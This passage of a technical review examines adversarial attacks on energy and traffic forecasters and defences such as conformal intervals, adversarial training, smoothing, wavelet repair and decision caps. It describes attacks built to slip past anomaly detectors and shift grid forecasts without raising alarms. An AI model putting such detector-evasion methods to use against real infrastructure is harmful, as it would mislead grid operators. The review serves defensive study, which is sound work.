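| Alarm when the interval is wide | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a window lies from the average normal window, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of the sensors. It would have ranked first in a test that used only the fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker evaded it on every window tried, with a median undetected shift of 54 cycles.

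ConfGuard's 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against a clean history. A persistent attacker can move the reference gradually, as in the 0.2 kW example. An idealised version of this attack, which gives an upper bound, caused false maintenance calls in 63.8% of healthy windows. Updating the reference only at inspections 25 cycles apart reduced this to 48.0%, but with inspections 50 cycles apart it was 65.5%, because the reference became too old to be useful.

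Attackers can also trigger the alarm on purpose. A perturbation designed to set off ConfGuard did so on 96.1% of attempts, which would flood the maintenance staff with alerts. An operator therefore needs a plan for what the forecaster does when the alarm goes off constantly.

A detector on a live stream can raise more false alarms than intended if its threshold is set as if overlapping windows were independent. When Arunkumar and colleagues set a threshold this way, aiming for 5% false alarms, a version of the detector with a five-prediction history flagged 14% of clean windows. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and a rejected prediction is not added to the history, so one false alarm can lead to a run of them. Calibrating on whole engine histories reduced the rate to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 engine histories for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

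The approach suits quantities with physical limits on how fast they change, such as the charge in a battery or the level in a tank. It suits household demand poorly, because switching on a kettle can legitimately add 2 kW in a minute.

### Why coverage fails under attack

The guarantee behind conformal intervals requires the new data point to be exchangeable with the calibration data. An attacker who alters only live inputs breaks this requirement, because the margin still reflects the model's errors on clean windows.

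The household interval from the INTARG section ran from 0.74 to 1.46 kW. If an attack lowers both ends by 0.4 kW, the interval becomes 0.34 to 1.06 kW and no longer contains a true draw of 1.10 kW. The operator gets no warning because the width is still 0.72 kW.

Coverage can fall quickly as an attack shifts forecasts further. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution and the interval has 90% coverage on clean data. Shifting each forecast by one standard deviation of the error reduces coverage to 74%, shifting it by two reduces coverage to 36%, and shifting it by three reduces coverage to 9%.

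An attacker can also tamper with the calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) treats this as a separate threat. With 100 calibration readings and a 90% target, the margin is the 91st-smallest error score. An attacker who makes five of the largest scores tiny lowers the margin to the original 86th-smallest score, and coverage drops to about 85%. A defender who expects up to five altered readings can use the 96th-smallest score instead. The paper develops this kind of worst-case correction for classifiers.

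### Intervals that allow for an attack

The same worst-case reasoning can protect intervals against altered live inputs. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, explain that robust conformal methods compute a provable limit on how far an attack can move the score, then enlarge the prediction set to match. For the three-reading toy forecaster, an attack with a budget of 0.1 kW can shift the forecast by at most 0.26 kW. Adding 0.26 kW to each end of any interval around that forecast keeps coverage at least as high as on clean inputs under every attack within the budget. An interval 0.72 kW wide would grow to 1.24 kW.

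No simple formula gives the largest shift for a neural network. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024) use neural-network verification, which calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output for every input in a given range. They present their method as the first of this type to support regression. One version runs verification during calibration and the other at every prediction, so only the second adds computation at each time step. Neither version corrects for ordinary seasonal changes in demand.

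For network intrusion classifiers, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) changes the inputs used to compute the score so that an attacker's alterations do not affect the score. This gives an exact guarantee instead of a bound. A similar method for forecasters might calculate prediction intervals only from inputs the attacker cannot alter.

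Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, take the simpler approach of attacking the calibration data too, so that the model's errors on it resemble those it will make under attack. They mention regression, but their theorems concern class probabilities and their experiments are on image classification, so the result does not yet cover forecasters.

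In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs with a 90% coverage target, an ordinarily trained network was calibrated with an attack of strength 8 (on the 0–255 scale of pixel values). Coverage was 89.3% against a test attack of the same strength, 93.0% against strength 2 and 85.2% against strength 14. The defender therefore has to guess the attack's strength roughly right. The prediction sets contained about eight of the ten classes, which makes them nearly useless.

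Training the network on attacked images of strength 12 reduced the sets to about 1.1 classes, with coverage of 90.0% at strength 8, but coverage fell to 70.7% at strength 2. This contradicts Qian and Xing's summary that coverage falls as the test attack gets stronger. Both training and testing used FGSM, so the network may have learned to handle only single steps of about the size it trained on. Anyone adapting the method to forecasts should test it on clean data and weak attacks as well as strong ones, and should use a stronger attack method than FGSM.

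### Whether to publish interval widths

An attacker who has the model's parameters gains nothing from published intervals because they can calculate each interval's width before the forecaster makes its prediction, as INTARG's attacker can.

An outsider who relies on published intervals can act only on the reading after the one that produced them. The width at 18:04, for example, depends on the 18:04 reading, which the forecaster has already used by the time the operator publishes the interval. This delay would rule out attacks on isolated moments of uncertainty, but not on an evening peak, when intervals stay wide for an hour or more. Day-ahead forecasts reveal more, because their intervals show which of tomorrow's hours are uncertain while there is still time to alter later inputs.

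However, users need the widths to decide how much spare capacity to hold. Publishing a constant width would hide the timing signal but also be less useful to them.

An attack that changes the interval widths may be a more serious risk. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that enlarges an image classifier's prediction sets without knowing the coverage level the defender has chosen. A similar attack on a forecaster could widen its intervals without changing the central forecast. An operator who buys reserve power in proportion to the width would then pay for unneeded reserves, and a test that measures only forecast error would not detect the harm.

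INTARG's results don't show whether prediction-interval widths help an attacker choose when to attack. The control run described for INTARG, which includes a trigger based on the forecast alone, would help an operator decide whether to publish the widths. For this purpose, the tester should feed each width to the width-based trigger only after the real publication delay, and add a trigger based on the time of day.

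## Making the forecaster harder to mislead

An alarm alone leaves the operator without a usable forecast. The operator can also train the model to respond less to false readings, average its forecasts over noisy copies of the input, or repair suspicious inputs before the model uses them. Each defence has a drawback, usually extra computing time or lower accuracy on clean data.

### Adversarial training

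Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on clean windows. Adversarial training looks for those that give the smallest average error after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each window:

minimise over θ the average of [ max ℒ( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

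1. Take a batch of clean windows and the true values that followed.
2. Attack each window using the model's current parameters, for example with PGD.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked windows, keeping the true values as targets.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Adversarial training pairs perturbed inputs with their true targets, unlike accidental retraining on falsified data, which also teaches the model to predict false values. The attacks have to be recomputed as the model's parameters change, because a perturbation that worked before an update may have little effect afterwards.

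For a linear one-step forecaster, a single FGSM step gives the exact inner maximum. With absolute error as the measure, the defender therefore minimises:

average |error| + ε · Σ|*w*ᵢ|

The second term is the error that the attack adds. With a budget ε of 0.1 kW, it is 0.26 kW for the toy forecaster but only 0.10 kW for one that repeats the last reading. Suppose their clean MAEs are 0.20 and 0.30 kW. Under attack, these rise to 0.46 and 0.40 kW, so adversarial training would lead to the cruder forecaster. With half the budget, they rise to only 0.33 and 0.35 kW, and adversarial training would lead to the toy forecaster, which is more accurate on clean data. The choice of ε therefore determines how much clean accuracy the defender gives up.

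This calculation assumes an attacker who knows the right direction and treats each window separately. A defender who trains against that attacker may give up accuracy to resist attacks that nobody could carry out on a live stream. Using a valid online attack in step 2 would avoid this, but none of the studies below does.

Generating the attacks also slows training, because each PGD step requires computing another gradient. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) found that training a classifier with 40-step PGD took 22 times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training does not slow the trained model's predictions.

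### An early defence and INTARG's baseline

Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting for Smart and Connected Infrastructures*, tried a simpler version. They averaged the household data by day, which left about 1,400 values, and trained an LSTM to predict each day's power from the previous day's. Its RMSE on clean data was 0.076, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then attacked the training data with five budgets, added the altered copies to the originals and trained a new model on both. The table shows the RMSE under attack.

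| ε | FGSM, original | FGSM, retrained | BIM, original | BIM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.086 |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.203 | 0.092 |
| 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.287 | 0.097 |
| 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.089 | 0.378 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.107 |

On clean data, the model retrained with FGSM examples had an RMSE of 0.076 and the one retrained with BIM examples had an RMSE of 0.080, so the defence reduced accuracy only slightly. But the printed algorithm computes every attack on the original model. The retrained models were therefore tested only on perturbations designed for the original, and an attacker who knew their new parameters would probably do more harm.

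The paper's summary reports a 72.41% fall in RMSE, but this compares the original model's average RMSE under BIM, 0.291, with the retrained model's RMSE on clean data. Using the retrained model's RMSE on attacked data instead gives a fall of about 67%. The second experiment, on predicting when hard disks will fail, has the same problem. Much of its 94.81% fall also comes from better accuracy on clean data, since retraining cut the clean RMSE from 0.072 to 0.013. Training on the same number of unaltered copies would have shown how much of that improvement came from the attacked data.

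BIM's lead over FGSM may also be an artefact. The printed pseudocode re-centres the permitted range on the altered readings after each step, so BIM can move a reading by up to 1.2 times ε. By interpolation, FGSM with that larger limit would give an RMSE of 0.128 at ε = 0.05 and 0.199 at ε = 0.10, almost the same as BIM.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use this work as the baseline for INTARG. Their six household baseline RMSEs for FGSM and BIM all match the table above to three decimal places, so they most likely copied the published figures. If so, the household ratios of up to 2.17 compare a CNN that predicts the next minute with an LSTM that predicts the next day, and cannot measure the effect of timing. Copying would also explain why the NI-FGSM baseline looked out of line with the other two, since Krishan and colleagues did not test NI-FGSM. They did not use the Pecan Street data either,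 so this problem does not affect the 2.42 ratio.

### Training against an attacker who avoids the alarm

Anand and Pappas replace the size budget with the operator's detector:

minimise over *f* the maximum over *a* ∈ *S* of the average squared error of *f*(*y* + *a*)

Here *y* is the stream of readings, *a* is the attack signal, and *S* contains every signal that leaves the detector's alarm rate unchanged. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The operator moves first by deploying a forecaster, expecting the attacker to find the best response.

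The attacker starts from clean readings and repeatedly changes them by a small step in the direction that increases the forecast error, recomputing the detector's score after each step. If the score passes the alarm threshold, the attacker undoes that step and stops. To defend the model, Anand and Pappas train it on clean data, then attack a small share of the training windows and fine-tune it on those windows with clean targets.

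Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each reading. In the main experiment, it predicted one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. They fine-tuned one copy against an autoencoder, another against a detector that measures the size of the forecast error, and a third against a conventional size limit, then tested each on 50 windows.

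| Limit on the attacker | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | Attack size | MAE per unit of attack | Added MAE per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast error | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size limit | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas conclude from the fifth column that training against the autoencoder makes the forecaster about 10% more robust than training against a size limit. But those figures include the clean error, which contributes less when the attack is large. The advantage disappears in the last column, where the clean error is subtracted first. The autoencoder also let the attacker cause twice as much error as the other detector did, which matters more to an operator than error per unit. The experiment includes no attack on the forecaster before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning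 helped.

Tests on three other datasets do include that comparison. They use the autoencoder as the detector and keep the attacks the same size before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Clean MAE, before and after | MAE under attack, before and after | Error added by the attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121, 0.0127 | 0.0692, 0.0655 | 0.057, 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.62, 7.35 | 12.06, 10.10 | 1.44, 2.75 |
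| US births | 379.1, 366.1 | 380.3, 367.2 | 1.2, 1.1 |

Only the traffic results show the expected trade-off, where fine-tuning reduced error under attack by about 5% but raised error on clean data by about 6%. On river flow, fine-tuning made the forecaster more accurate on clean data but more sensitive to the attack, which added nearly twice as much error as before. Anand and Pappas suggest that fine-tuning reduces overfitting, which would explain the better clean accuracy. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for the river operator, because its total error is lower both with and without the attack. On the births data, the attack was too weak to test the defence.

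### What makes a state-space forecaster sensitive

To find out which parts of the model amplify an attack, Anand and Pappas study a linear version of Spacetime, whose forecasts are a matrix *H* times the input. An attack of overall size 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes, can then shift the forecasts by at most the largest singular value of *H*. The entry that links reading *j* to the forecast at position *i*, counting from zero, is:

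*H*ᵢⱼ = *C̄*(*Ā* + *B̄K̄*)ⁱ · Σₖ *Ā*^(ℓ−1−*k*) *B̄* *C* *A*^(*k*−*j*) *B*

The model has an encoder, which reads the window of ℓ values, and a decoder, which makes the forecasts. The matrix *A* updates the encoder's state at each reading, and *Ā* updates the decoder's state. *K̄* feeds the decoder's predictions back in as its next inputs, and the remaining matrices carry values in and out.

The bound depends mainly on the powers of the matrices. If each update multiplied the state by 0.95, a false reading from 60 steps ago would keep only 5% of its effect, but with a factor of 1.05, its effect would grow almost 19-fold. An unstable encoder or decoder is therefore most dangerous with a long window. Instability in the feedback loop matters more over a long horizon. A factor of 1.05 per step nearly doubles the error after 12 steps. The bound also grows with the square root of the decoder's state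 dimension, but this part of the bound is loose. In a small experiment, tripling the dimension from 2 to 6 raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

In the same experiments, error under attack rose with both window length and horizon. But the window-length test only weakly supports the theory, because its encoders were stable, with factors between 0.87 and 0.93. A developer can still use the analysis by checking these factors after training and rejecting models where they exceed 1.

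### An attack that only scales the readings

A nearly linear forecaster has another weakness. If the attacker multiplies every reading by 1.2, the forecast also rises by about 20%, so the attacker can predict the effect without the model. For a detector that raises an alarm when the forecast error exceeds δ, and a forecaster that is accurate on clean data, the formula that Anand and Pappas derive reduces to:

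size of altered input = size of clean input × (1 ± (δ − *s*) / size of true future values)

Here *s* is a safety margin. Suppose the next true value is 2.0 kW, the alarm threshold is 0.5 kW and the margin is 0.1 kW. The attacker can then scale the readings up by (0.5 − 0.1) / 2.0, or 20%. The calculation requires the threshold and the true future values, so a live attacker would have to estimate the future values. It also checks only the error of the resulting forecast, so the altered readings themselves might still set off an alarm as they arrive.

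On the traffic data, this scaling attack produced an MAE of 0.2607, compared with 0.0692 for gradient descent. With this detector, the attacker is trying to raise the same quantity that triggers the alarm, so no attack can pass the threshold undetected, and the strongest attack is the one that comes closest to it. The threshold for traffic was 1, which limits the average error over 12 hours to 1/√12, or 0.289. Scaling reached 90% of that limit in one calculation, partly because it spreads the error evenly over the 12 hours. Gradient descent did worse because it took small steps and stopped well below the limit, not because the gradient was wrong.

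Gradient descent can do much better with a suitable step size. In the electricity experiment, the threshold of 400 limited the MAE to 115, and gradient descent reached 108 even on a fine-tuned forecaster. Robust training offers limited protection in this setting because an attacker with no size limit can make a larger change. Lowering the threshold would reduce the harm but cause more false alarms.

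### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, makes a forecast from each and combines the results. Yoon, Park and colleagues extended the method from classifiers to forecasters that output probabilities in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022).

For example, a forecaster whose only input is the latest reading, *x*, might predict 1 kW if *x* is below 2 kW and 3 kW otherwise, so a tiny change near 2 kW can move the forecast by 2 kW. Smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to *x* and averages the resulting forecasts, which gives 1 + 2Φ((*x* − 2)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

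| Latest reading | No smoothing | σ = 0.5 kW | σ = 1 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 kW | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.62 |
| 1.95 kW | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 2.05 kW | 3.00 | 2.08 | 2.04 |

With σ = 0.5 kW, raising the reading from 1.95 to 2.05 kW moves the forecast by only 0.16 kW. Doubling σ to 1 kW halves that shift. But if the right forecast for a reading of 1.50 kW is 1 kW, smoothing adds an error of 0.32 kW with σ = 0.5 kW and 0.62 kW with σ = 1 kW.

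The guarantee limits how far an attack can move the whole forecast distribution. Yoon and colleagues measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance *W*₁, the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. For a very small attack δ, they prove that:

*W*₁ / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(*G*(*r*))) d*r*

*G*(*r*) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is below *r*, and φ is the normal density. In the example, the right-hand side is at most 2 × 0.399 / 0.5, or about 1.6 kW of forecast per kW of input. This bound equals the steepest slope of the smoothed forecast. For larger attacks, the shift is at most a constant times ‖δ‖₂, provided extreme forecasts are rare enough for every input.

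The attack size ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 60 readings by 0.1 kW each gives an attack of size 0.77, so the guaranteed limit on the forecast shift is nearly eight times the limit for changing one reading by 0.1 kW. Smoothing also doesn't protect a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out and leaves the forecast unchanged. It helps only where the model responds more sharply than it does on average across nearby inputs.

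Yoon and colleagues tested the method on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, and compared it with training on noisy data. The table shows the total absolute error at the last forecast step as a share of the total true value, first on clean data and then under an attack of relative size 1.0. For the traffic data, an attack of this size amounts to changing each of 96 readings by about 10%.

| Dataset | No defence | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
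|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036, 0.210 | 0.043, 0.192 | 0.022, 0.117 | 0.023, 0.099 |
| Traffic | 0.183, 0.435 | 0.229, 0.389 | 0.179, 0.378 | 0.213, 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0.093, 0.403 | 0.093, 0.401 | 0.086, 0.306 | 0.086, 0.307 |

Noisy training helped more than smoothing on all three datasets and didn't harm accuracy on clean data, but it comes with no guarantee. The attacks used the smoothed models' forecasts, so they took the noise into account.

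In a second experiment, closer to a live attack, Yoon and colleagues appended one false reading to the window and measured how much the remaining forecasts changed. They smoothed only the new reading and later inputs. When the false value was twice the true one, the exchange-rate forecasts changed by 15.0% without a defence, 10.1% with smoothing and 3.6% with noisy training. But when the new reading was genuine, smoothing raised the change from 0.3% to 2.4%. Forecasts that change little aren't necessarily accurate. The false values were also preset multiples of the true ones, and a real attacker could choose more effective values.

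### Attacks through other series

Some forecasters predict several related series together, which lets an attacker mislead the forecast for one by altering others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) studied this with ten series at a time in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. Their strongest defence trains a second network to increase the forecaster's error by altering a few series. Training alternates between this network and the forecaster, which learns to resist the attacks.

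They also proved a smoothing guarantee that holds for attacks of any size. It limits the change in any forecast probability to √*d*‖δ‖/σ, where *d* is the number of series. With ten series and σ = 0.5, this limit exceeds 1 for any attack larger than 0.16, which makes it useless there because a probability cannot change by more than 1 anyway.

The table shows the average quantile loss, a scaled pinball loss, under a PGD attack that could alter every series except those whose forecasts it targeted.

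| Dataset | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, clean | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, attacked | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, attacked | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

The generator removed almost all of the attack's effect on traffic forecasts but helped little with electricity forecasts. When a randomised attack altered three electricity series, the loss was higher with the generator (0.808) than with no defence (0.725). Smoothing used a model already trained on noisy data and added little to the benefit of that training.

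### Several models in place of one

Researchers have recently looked for alternatives to adversarial training that take less computation. Han trained six classifiers, five of which each distort their input in a different way, such as by adding noise or setting some values to zero, and averaged their outputs. Training took 6.5 times as long as training one ordinary model but less than a third as long as PGD training, though each prediction requires running all six models. Accuracy under PGD was 55.9%, compared with 53.8% for PGD training and 43.7% for no defence, but PGD training did better against BIM.

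Han argues that the random distortions work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. This is a reason to doubt the defense, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws and recover a useful direction.

The same concern applies to a moving-target defence, which keeps changing the model that makes the forecast. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) created a pool of forecasters by adding noise to different parts of one transformer's parameters. They trained each forecaster on attacked data, then averaged the forecasts of a few chosen at random each time. On household appliance data attacked by BIM with a budget of 0.5, the undefended model had an RMSE of 3.865 and the pool had an RMSE of 0.079.

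Training the pools took 6 to 91 times as long as training the original model. Bhardwaj and colleagues also did not compare the pools with one adversarially trained forecaster used on its own, which might have done nearly as well without any switching. They leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew the pool could perturb the input to raise its members' average error.

### Repairing the input

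Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the model receives the input. *NADD* (2026), a study of image classifiers, contrasts it with adversarial training, which does poorly against attacks missing from the training set. It purifies inputs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. Such a purifier adds noise to bury the perturbation, then removes the noise. *TARO* (2026) notes that more noise hides more of the attack but also destroys more of the image. It reports gains over earlier purifiers under adaptive attacks, again on images.

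For energy forecasts, *Detect, Repair and Audit* uses a faster method based on wavelets, which separate a series into a smooth part and details at several scales. If a detector rejects a window, the system finds a similar clean window from the same customer's history and uses it to set how much it shrinks the rejected window's details.

The simplest wavelet stores the average of two readings and half their difference. For readings of 1.00 and 1.04 kW, these are 1.02 and 0.02. If an attacker lowers the first reading by 0.1 kW and raises the second by the same amount, the average stays at 1.02 but the half-difference grows to 0.12. Shrinking the half-difference by 0.1 restores the original readings. If the attacker instead raises both readings by 0.1 kW, the average rises to 1.12 and the half-difference stays at 0.02. The same repair then shrinks the half-difference to zero and produces two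 readings of 1.12 kW, which keeps the attacker's increase and removes the real difference between the readings.

Repair reduced the error in the altered inputs by up to 83%, but the benefit to the forecasts could be larger or smaller. Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst. The limit for grid control messages is 16 milliseconds, including sending, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message.

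The study assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its calibrated settings. The two attacks it tests, DGA and a generator of realistic anomalies called GenIAS, were not designed to evade this defence. A slow, smooth drift would be the obvious next test, particularly since the defence adds the windows it accepts to the trusted history that guides later repairs.

### How the defences compare

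| Defence | Clean error | Work per forecast | Attacks covered | Adaptive test | Online test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies (Krishan and colleagues) | Up to 5% higher on household data | One forecast | FGSM, BIM | No | No |
| Training against a detector (Anand and Pappas) | 31% lower to 6% higher | One forecast | Attacks that raise no alarm | Gradient attack that knows the detector | No |
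| Smoothing (Yoon and colleagues) | Up to 25% higher at the last step | 100 noisy samples | Small changes across the window | Attack on the smoothed model | One false reading, not optimised |
| Attack generator (Liu, Park and colleagues) | 19% to 25% lower | One forecast | Changes to a few other series | No | No |
| Model pool (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | – | Several forecasts | FGSM, BIM, PGD | No | No |
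| Wavelet repair (*Detect, Repair and Audit*) | Changes only for rejected windows | About 8 ms, including detection | Black-box attacks | No | Windows in time order, but no attack that plans ahead |

Smoothing with 100 samples adds less computation to DeepAR than it may seem, because DeepAR already draws 100 sample paths for an ordinary forecast. A model that outputs a single number would need 100 times as many runs.

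No study in the table tested an attacker who alters readings as they arrive, plans for later forecasts and knows the defence. A tester could fill this gap by running the predictive attack or the three-query attack described earlier against the defended forecaster. If the defence is randomised, the attacker should average over many of its random draws at each step.

An operator who can retrain the model can sensibly start with noisy training, which needs little extra computation and improved accuracy on clean data in most of these tests. Adversarial training, with attacks recomputed as the model changes, is worth trying next. An operator who can't retrain a pretrained forecaster has to rely on smoothing, repair and measures outside the model.

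### Limits outside the model

Some of those measures work regardless of the form of the attack. The first is to restrict who can write to the data feed. Digital signatures can stop an intruder from altering readings on their way to the forecaster, but not from falsifying them inside a compromised meter. *Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes that the attacker controls some of the meters but not the forecasting system, which is a reasonable starting point for a threat model.

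Independent sensors help against a compromised meter. If three meters measure the same load and the forecaster uses the middle reading, an attacker who controls one meter cannot move the input outside the range of the other two. When extra meters are too expensive, the operator can check that the household readings on a line add up to roughly the supply at its substation, after allowing for losses.

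Device logs can also contain signs of an attack. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, a language model searches the logs of several devices for these signs, and a person checks its report. The model found 77.78% of the attack windows in a test dataset. The method is too unreliable to replace the other measures, but it could help an operator decide which readings to keep out of the training archive.

The operator can also cap how far one forecast can move a decision. Suppose a battery controller has a fallback forecast of 2.0 kW, based on the same hour in earlier weeks, and may depart from it by at most 0.5 kW. If an attack lowers the main forecast to 0.8 kW, the controller plans for 1.5 kW. If the true load is 2.4 kW, the error is 0.9 kW instead of 1.6 kW. The cap also restricts correct forecasts of unusual demand. If the main forecast correctly predicts a load of 4.0 kW, the controller still plans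 for only 2.5 kW. The operator can use past clean forecasts to check how often a given cap would have restricted them.

The fallback, like a detector's reference, should come from data the attacker cannot alter. An attacker can push the forecast to the cap at every step, so a battery that loses little charge in one minute might still be empty by the end of the evening. That loss would be limited by a second cap on the total departure from the fallback plan over several hours.
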